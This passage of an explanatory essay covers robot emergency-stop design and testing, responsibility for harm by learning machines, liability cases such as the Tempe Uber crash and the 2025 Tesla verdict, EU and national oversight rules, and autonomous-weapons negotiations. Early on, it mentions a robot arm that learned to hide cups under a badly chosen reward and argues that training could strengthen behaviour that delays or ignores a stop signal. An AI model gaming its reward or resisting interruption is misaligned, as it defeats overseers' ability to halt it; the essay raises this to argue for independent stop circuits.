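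Suppose such a car is on a road where 600 vehicles an hour use its lane, and there is a lay-by 200 metres ahead. If it stops at once and waits half an hour for rescue, about 300 drivers have to notice it and get around it. If it drives to the lay-by at 30 km/h, it arrives in 24 seconds, and only about four vehicles come up behind it in that time. Driving on would be the wrong choice if its cameras had failed, so the car needs to identify which part has failed first.

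A stopped car can also block an ambulance or trap its passengers beside fast traffic, as happened in Wuhan. A company that counts every stop as a minimal risk condition will miss such cases in its safety figures. A better record would include where the car stopped, how long it stayed and whether it could have reached somewhere safer.

### Why the stop shouldn't depend on the software

A robot's software can freeze while its motors keep turning. If the stop button only sends a message to that software, pressing it then will not stop the motors. A separate circuit that cuts power to the motors works whatever the software is doing.

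Software that interprets language or learns from rewards is another reason for a separate circuit. When a language model runs a robot, it has to interpret a spoken "stop" like any other text, and it may apply the word only to the current step. Suppose the robot arm that learned to hide cups also lost reward every time someone stopped it. If the stop signal passed through the software being trained, training could strengthen any behaviour that delayed or ignored the signal.

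A robot that balances needs its software to get down safely, so a separate circuit is harder to arrange. One compromise is a category 1 stop with a fixed time limit. Pressing the button signals the main software to make the robot sit and starts an independent timer that cuts the power after two seconds. The robot is on the floor by then if the software works, but otherwise it falls when the power is cut, so people still have to stay at least its full height away, and further if its arms could be raised.

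### A test plan for a stop function

OSHA warns employers against simply trusting the company that installed a robot, or just looking the robot over. A fuller test could go as follows:

1. Write down what each kind of stop should halt, how quickly, and in what position the robot should end up.
2. Run the robot at its highest speed with its heaviest load, and press every emergency stop button in every operating mode. Measure the stopping time ten times and compare the longest result with the T in the distance calculation.
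3. Send a start command while the stop is in force, then reset the button. The robot should stay still both times.
4. Freeze the main software on purpose and press the button again.
5. Let go of any three-position switch, then squeeze it hard.
6. Cut the connection in the worst places, such as in a lift, under a bridge or at a junction on a test track. Then try a connection that works in only one direction, and one that returns while the robot is already parking.
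7. Cut the connection to the whole fleet at once.
8. Repeat the tests at fixed intervals and after any new software, new tool or brake repair.

Testers should attach a slack safety line to a balancing robot before they cut the power, and mark how far from its feet the robot would land.

A robot that passes these tests may still have an unreliable stop. If a stop works ten times out of ten, its true failure rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. Bringing that figure down to 1% takes about 300 stops without a failure, and even 1% is far too high for an emergency stop. Engineers therefore also have to examine how the circuit could fail. ISO 13849-2, which ISO is revising, covers this kind of validation and when engineers may rule out a particular fault. One simple check is to disconnect the wire to the stop button while the robot is running, which should stop the robot rather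 than just disable the button.

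## Who answers for what a robot does, and what the law requires

If a robot hurts someone because nobody stopped it in time, someone has to decide who pays, who deserves blame and who must change the design, and the answers can differ. A dog owner may have to pay the person their dog bit even if the owner did nothing wrong, and a driver can deserve blame for speeding even if nobody gets hurt.

### The responsibility gap

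Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that learning machines can do harm for which nobody is responsible. People usually blame the operator for using a machine badly or the manufacturer for building it badly. Both answers assume the person had control, which for Matthias includes knowing the relevant facts and being free to choose otherwise. One of his examples is a lift that learns from the traffic in a building and one day leaves an executive stranded for half an hour, at some cost to his business. Nothing is broken, the manufacturer didn't program the lift to do this, and the building's manager couldn't have predicted it. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or face a gap that ordinary ideas of responsibility can't fill.

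Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs a column of soldiers who have clearly surrendered. The programmers can say they warned the army of the risk, or that the machine has kept learning since they finished it. The commander sent the aircraft but didn't choose the target. Punishing the machine makes no sense, because it can't suffer. Sparrow thinks a just war requires that somebody can fairly be held responsible for each death, so he concludes that armies shouldn't use such weapons.

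In both arguments, the step from "nobody could predict this act" to "nobody had enough control to be responsible" is too quick. We blame someone who lets an aggressive dog loose in a playground, even though they can't predict which child it will bite. Similarly, the engineers whose robot arm learned to hide cups couldn't have predicted the hiding, but they could have known that a badly chosen reward tends to produce odd behaviour. The responsibility gap is therefore narrower than Matthias suggests. It remains where nobody could have foreseen even the kind of harm and everyone had taken reasonable care, which is also true of some accidents that don't involve robots.

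### Assigning duties in advance

In *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare* (2015), Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed that before an army uses an autonomous robot, a person of high enough rank should voluntarily accept responsibility for whatever the robot does. If nobody accepts, the army should not use it.

Having a general sign to accept responsibility for a robot in advance works well for payment and punishment by an employer, because people can agree to take on such duties. It works less well for blame, because signing doesn't mean the general foresaw or chose a later bombing. The signature is probably most useful before the robot is deployed, since a general who will have to answer for the robot has a strong reason to ask for the test results. That only helps if the general can understand them, as the tracing condition requires.

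Legislatures have begun to assign duties in a similar way. Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government can authorise a self-driving car only if a company takes responsibility for how it drives. While the car is driving itself, the person in the driving seat is immune from most charges about how it drives. The government plans to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027.

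The European Union's new Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, the date from which member states must apply it. It treats software as a product and requires courts to consider a product's ability to keep learning when they decide whether it was defective. A manufacturer therefore can't escape liability just by pointing out that the robot learned the harmful behaviour later. Matthias's executive could not claim compensation under the directive, because it covers injury, damaged property and lost data but not a missed business deal.

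### Blame on the nearest operator

Assigning duties in advance can also go wrong. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish warned that when an automated system fails, people tend to blame the nearest human operator, even if that person had little control over it. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, Elish argues, the operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology and the company behind it. Her cases include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where misleading instruments contributed to the operators' mistakes, and the 2009 loss of Air France flight 447, in which the autopilot disconnected and left the pilots in a situation they didn't understand.

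Elish fears that the wrong person will answer for the harm, whereas Matthias feared that nobody would. A company can create a crumple zone on purpose, as the imaginary supermarket did when it made its remote assistants contractually responsible for obstructions they had no way to clear.

### The prosecution after the Tempe crash

In 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe while its operator was looking at her phone. Prosecutors had several possible defendants. In March 2019, a county attorney announced that there was no basis for criminal charges against Uber. A grand jury charged the operator with negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023, she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Uber had settled with members of the victim's family within two weeks of the crash, on undisclosed terms.

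The case doesn't fit Matthias's argument well. The software didn't account for people outside crosswalks, and it delayed emergency braking. Both were ordinary design decisions, and a careful reviewer could have foreseen the danger in each.

The case fits Elish's warning better, because prosecutors charged only the operator in the car. But she was partly at fault, since she could have put the phone away, and an attentive driver would probably have had time to respond. The greater unfairness is that nobody faced criminal charges for switching off Volvo's own emergency braking or for removing the second person from the car, although these decisions affected every trip.

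Uber had assigned duties in advance, but that didn't prevent this. The operator's job was to watch the road, and the written assignment made it easy to show that she had failed. Spreading the blame more fairly would have required an equally clear assignment higher up, such as a named manager who answered for the decision to use one operator instead of two.

### The Tesla verdict of 2025

A civil case in Florida arose from a crash in Key Largo in April 2019. The driver of a Tesla Model S was using Autopilot, which steers and controls speed while the driver supervises. He dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran through a junction at the end of the road and hit a parked vehicle and the couple standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and Dillon Angulo was seriously injured.

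Tesla argued that the driver alone was at fault. He had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's speed control, and he admitted he had not been watching the road. The plaintiffs replied that Tesla had designed Autopilot for motorways but let drivers use it elsewhere, and had encouraged them to trust it too much.

On 1 August 2025 a federal jury in Miami put 67% of the responsibility on the driver and 33% on Tesla. It valued the harm at $129 million and added $200 million to punish Tesla:

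- Tesla's share of the compensation: 0.33 × $129 million ≈ $42.6 million
- With the punitive damages: $42.6 million + $200 million ≈ $242.6 million

The driver had already settled separately with the plaintiffs. Tesla said it would appeal.

The jury therefore found the nearest operator mainly responsible but also held the manufacturer partly responsible, which is some evidence against a general responsibility gap. Civil courts can divide fault among several parties, while a criminal court must decide whether each defendant is guilty. The verdict is weaker evidence about robots that drive without supervision, since this driver was supposed to be watching. One jury's percentages also don't bind other juries, and establishing how the duties were divided took more than six years and a trial.

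The closest thing a driverless robotaxi has to an operator may be a remote agent who looked at the scene for a few seconds. An agent in Michigan told a Waymo car in Austin that a school bus had no active signals. Waymo had decided that one person's answer would be enough to make the car move, so its decision matters as well as the agent's answer, even though the agent would be easy to blame.

### Recording who decided what

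An owner can prepare for an investigation before any accident happens. A short procedure is:

1. List the decisions that affect what the robot can do to people, including decisions to remove a safeguard.
2. Name one person for each decision. Record the date, the evidence they had and the alternatives they rejected.
3. Write down what power each person has to change the robot or stop it. If someone carries more blame than power, change the assignment.
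4. While the robot works, log its software version, its requests, the answers it gets and what the operator's screen showed.
5. Update the list after any change in software, staff or surroundings, and ask each named person to confirm their entry.
6. After an accident, copy the record before anyone can edit it. Read it from the earliest decision forwards.

For the Uber car, the record would have had at least five entries: the one-second pause, the disabled Volvo braking, the reduction to one operator, the failure to review the camera recordings, and the operator's phone. Only the last was the operator's doing. An investigator who started with that entry would have identified her within minutes and might not have looked for the others.

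The procedure can work against the company, because a victim's lawyer can ask for the record too. Managers may therefore prefer vague minutes that name a committee, which is a good reason for the law to require such records rather than rely on companies' goodwill.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act uses the term "provider" for the company that develops an AI system and "deployer" for an organisation that uses it. Article 14 covers only "high-risk" systems. Their providers must design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The overseers must be able to:

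- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for faults;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- ignore, override or reverse the output;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state.

Under the EU AI Act, oversight measures must match the risk, the setting and the system's degree of autonomy. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The Act doesn't generally require anyone to approve each action or watch constantly, so a robot can work with a person on the loop who checks on it occasionally.

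Article 14 applies to fewer robots than its wording suggests. An AI system is high-risk if its use is on a list, which includes certain kinds of police work. It is also high-risk if it is a regulated product that needs an outside assessment, or a safety component of one. A surgical robot that relies on AI will often qualify, but a robot vacuum cleaner normally won't. Article 14 does not apply directly to road vehicles and civil drones, which have their own EU safety laws, but the Commission must take the article's requirements into account when it writes new rules under those laws. The Act excludes systems for purely military use.

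Under the original Act, these duties would have applied from August 2026 for the listed uses and from August 2027 for regulated products. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. They also agreed to exempt machinery from direct application of the Act and to let the Commission add requirements for AI under the Machinery Regulation instead. The oversight rules for a factory arm whose safety system learns would therefore come from that regulation. Manufacturers should check the consolidated text for the date that applies to their product.

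Article 14 requires overseers to be able to notice faults but sets no minimum for how often they must succeed, so it leaves open the problem that Ben Green identified in oversight rules. A company could teach its supervisors about automation bias, install a stop button and still not know whether they would press it in time.

### The EU Machinery Regulation

The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive. It is more specific than the directive about mobile robots. Its term "autonomous mobile machinery" covers machines that can travel and work without an operator's constant involvement, such as warehouse carts and driverless tractors.

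Where relevant, such a machine needs a "supervisory function", which lets a person receive information and alerts from a distance. The supervisor must be able to stop and restart the machine remotely, or send it to a safe position. The machine may accept these commands only when the supervisor can see its working area, directly or through cameras, and its protective devices are working. The machine must not be able to operate when the supervisory function isn't active.

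That last rule makes part of the participation claim true by law. A cart in a European warehouse might be able to carry goods with no supervisor connected, but its manufacturer has to build it so that it won't. The regulation defines supervision as non-permanent, so the supervisor doesn't have to watch the screen all the time. It leaves the number of machines one person may supervise to the manufacturer's risk assessment.

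The regulation still generally requires machines to have an emergency stop, except where one would not reduce the risk. Machines that learn must not act beyond their defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct them at all times to keep them safe. If software performs a safety function, the machine must also record data on its safety-related decisions, and the data must be kept for a year. These records would help with the fourth step of the procedure above, but they wouldn't show who chose the task, the movement space or the supervisor's workload.

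### Remote staff for driverless vehicles

In the United States, federal regulators require companies to report certain crashes and can order recalls, but they don't specify who must watch a driverless vehicle or how quickly a person must respond to it. After seven companies described very different practices, Senator Markey asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration to investigate and said he was working on legislation, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*.

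States have filled some of the gap. A California law that took effect in July 2026 lets police send the manufacturer a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule, since there is no driver to ticket. Police and fire crews must be able to reach a person by phone and through a voice link in the car. When they send an electronic order to clear an emergency area, the company has two minutes to direct its cars to leave or avoid that area.

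Texas mainly focuses on the responsible company. Its law treats the owner of the driving system as the operator when police enforce traffic rules, even if the owner is nowhere near the car. EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) reports that the state added licensing, emergency response plans and stronger oversight of fleets after robotaxis got in the way of emergency crews.

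Since 2021, German road traffic law has required a "technical supervisor" for driverless vehicles in approved areas. The supervisor must be a human who can deactivate the vehicle and approve a manoeuvre it proposes. The supervisor doesn't have to watch the trip continuously but must respond when the vehicle signals.

A December 2023 guide from China's transport ministry lets fully automated taxis run without anyone on board in approved areas if remote safety officers look after them, with at least one officer for every three vehicles. At that ratio, Waymo's fleet of 3,000 cars would need 1,000 officers on duty instead of about 70. The mandatory standard that China finished after the Wuhan stoppage concentrates on the vehicle rather than staffing.

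These rules ask for different things, and a robot that satisfies one may fail another:

| Rule | A person during operation? | Ability to intervene? | Who is responsible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Assigned overseers, not constant watching | Yes, including a safe stop | Provider and deployer |
| EU Machinery Regulation | A supervisor where relevant, not constant watching | Yes, by remote stop, restart or safe position | Mainly the manufacturer |
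| US federal rules | No | No specific rule for remote staff | The company |
| California | A person whom emergency crews can reach | Yes, to clear an emergency area | The manufacturer |
| Texas | No | Through the company's emergency plan | The company |
| Germany | A technical supervisor who responds to requests | Yes, by deactivating the vehicle | The vehicle's keeper |
| China's 2023 guide | A remote safety officer for every three vehicles | Yes, through that officer | The transport company |

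The California rule looks most useful if the San Francisco blackout were repeated, because it tests what a company can do with a whole fleet at once. The Chinese ratio would put far more people on duty, but they might still respond too slowly if the connection failed, as it seems to have in Wuhan.

### The American directive on autonomous weapons

The Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons are in Directive 3000.09. The January 2023 version uses the usual definition of an autonomous weapon system and requires such weapons to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

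This doesn't require a person to approve each attack. The Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, says the judgement can be about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and doesn't require manual control. The weapon must finish its attack within the time and area its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it has to break off the attack or request further input from the operator.

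Most new autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials before formal development and again before use in the field. Exceptions include some weapons that defend a base or ship against incoming missiles while an operator supervises. The deputy secretary can waive the review if the military need is urgent.

The directive is an internal policy, so the Pentagon can change it without a vote in Congress. Its definitions were still under discussion in 2026. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues for updating them instead of fully rewriting them. In October the Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command (Stanciuc, *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, 2026). The new command may well increase the need to clarify the word "appropriate", which the directive doesn't define by any number of seconds, targets or people.

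### The Red Cross position

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has called since 2021 for binding international limits on autonomous weapons, including bans on those whose effects people can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and on those that target people. In its August 2026 working paper, the ICRC (2026) again asked for a ban on targeting humans directly. It would allow the remaining autonomous weapons to attack only things that are military objectives by their nature, such as tanks. A bridge or a lorry may become a military objective because of how an army uses it, but the ICRC doesn't want a machine to make that judgement.

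The two rules cover different weapons. If the Ukrainian account of the Zaporizhzhia strike is correct, the drone was searching for propane tanks, so a ban on targeting people would not have applied. The limit on objectives would have prohibited the strike, because a city petrol station is not military by nature. The Ukrainian test near Chasiv Yar, in which drones were reportedly set to attack everything in an area, would have broken both rules.

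Besides a responsible commander, the ICRC wants limits on how long, how widely and how often a weapon can attack, and enough supervision for a person to intervene and switch it off in time. Some munitions can't be recalled after launch, so a strict version of this supervision requirement would exclude weapons that the American directive permits.

### "Context-appropriate human judgement and control"

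Diplomats negotiate about these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. They call the human role "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The ICRC and campaigners prefer the word "control", while "judgement" is closer to the wording of the American directive. "Context-appropriate" allows the amount and timing of human involvement to vary with the weapon and the place.

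The phrase leaves open whether control can end at launch. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* says that in 2025 the chair of the expert group asked states whether people could exercise control indirectly, before a weapon selects its target. A state that accepts indirect control could argue that a commander who carefully chose the area and the type of target had done enough, while a state that rejects it would want somebody who can still intervene. Both could accept the same text, so their disagreement might not surface until someone has to apply it.

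According to Reaching Critical Will, the chair's draft of December 2025 also moved the phrase from the part on existing duties under the laws of war to the part on duties specific to autonomous weapons. The move matters because a state that considers existing law sufficient can accept a restatement of old duties more easily than a new duty.

Campaigners care less about the wording than about what happens when control is missing. Human Rights Watch (2025) described the phrase as related to "meaningful human control", which it had long demanded. In January 2026 it objected that the draft required judgement and control without making clear that weapons that did not allow for them were illegal. It also objected that the chair had deleted a requirement that a weapon's effects be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. The draft that the ICRC reviewed in August again included a similar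 requirement.

The expert group was still debating the order of the words in 2026. According to a UN transcript, Greece's delegate said that Greece preferred the original wording but could accept "control and human judgment", because the text made clear that humans exercise the control. On 4 September the experts adopted their report by consensus.

The report also describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as weapons and technical components that together can identify, select and engage a target, causing loss of life, without a human operator's intervention. In EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the legal scholar Aurel Sari argues that this leaves important questions open. Earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated", which would have excluded a weather station that sends data to a missile battery, because the battery can fire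 without it. The new wording requires only that the components operate together. In a network where any of several sensors may find the target, the "weapon" could be a different set of machines each time. Armies might then have to review sensors that nobody designed as weapons, and it would be harder to name the operator who is supposed to exercise appropriate judgement.

### The review conference of November 2026

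The member states met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026 to decide what to do with the experts' report. Seven of them, including Austria and Panama, had proposed 25 days of negotiations on a new protocol in 2027 (Løvold, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*, 2026). Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru suggested a slower timetable, with 15 days in 2027 and 15 in 2028 (Løvold, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, 2026).

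The convention works by consensus, so one state can block a decision. Russia objected to the agenda on the first day and kept observers out, including the European Union. Diplomats carried on in informal meetings. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, follows the mandate as it became weaker:

- By Thursday evening, "consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol".
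- On Friday afternoon, the text proposed a "framework protocol", though few people seemed to know what that was.
- At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, it proposed to negotiate an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Whether it would be binding was already open.
- By 3:30 a.m., "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" had disappeared.

The final decision gives the experts until 2028 to draft an instrument by consensus. States will then decide whether it becomes a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that the Swiss government, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the mandate "a significant step forward". The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. Both reactions are understandable, because states have agreed for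 the first time to write a text, but Russia or the United States can still block it in 2028.

### The case for binding rules and the case against

Halfway through the conference, the campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favor of a treaty. The title of its announcement, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, is slightly stronger than Jurist's report that these states supported negotiating a binding instrument or were open to it. In October, 163 countries had voted for a UN resolution on the subject, but that vote doesn't commit them to a treaty.

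These states argue that governments wrote the laws of war for human decisions, not automated ones. ThePrint reports that Robert in den Bosch, who chaired the expert group, told Reuters that supporters of new rules also see gaps in accountability, because existing duties fall on states and individuals, not machines. Sparrow's problem arises in law too, because a court usually has to establish what a commander knew or intended, and a commander who sent out a drone in good faith may not have intended anything it did.

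The United States prefers voluntary guidelines, and at the conference it proposed five more years of talks about them. It argues that existing law is sufficient and that no fixed level of human judgement suits every situation. It told the UN, in a submission quoted by the Lieber Institute, that a computer might perform some functions better. A ship under missile attack is a good example, since a crew that had to approve each shot might respond too slowly to survive.

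Russia also says that the laws of war already cover these weapons. It has argued that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns with states' defence interests and stay within the consensus framework. According to Stanciuc, two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel resisted binding rules too. France wanted a mix of binding and non-binding rules.

The claim that existing law is enough has some merit. Attacking a petrol station that isn't a military objective is illegal, whether a pilot or a program selects the target. But existing law doesn't specify how long a drone may search for a target, how large an area it may cover or whether someone must be able to call it off. The American directive sets its own limits on time and area, which suggests that the Pentagon also finds the general law insufficient in practice.

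The argument about missile defence is a good reason to reject a single rule for every weapon, but a treaty could make an exception for such systems, as Amoroso and Tamburrini propose, so it is a weak reason to reject binding rules altogether. Verification is a harder problem for supporters of binding rules. An army could change a drone's software so that it no longer needs approval, and an inspector who examined the drone the week before would have found nothing wrong.

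Løvold thinks states serious about binding rules will now have to pursue them outside the convention. Governments did this with anti-personnel mines, which they banned through a separate treaty in 1997. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could avoid the Russian and American vetoes, but it would bind only the states that joined it, and neither Russia nor the United States joined the mine treaty.
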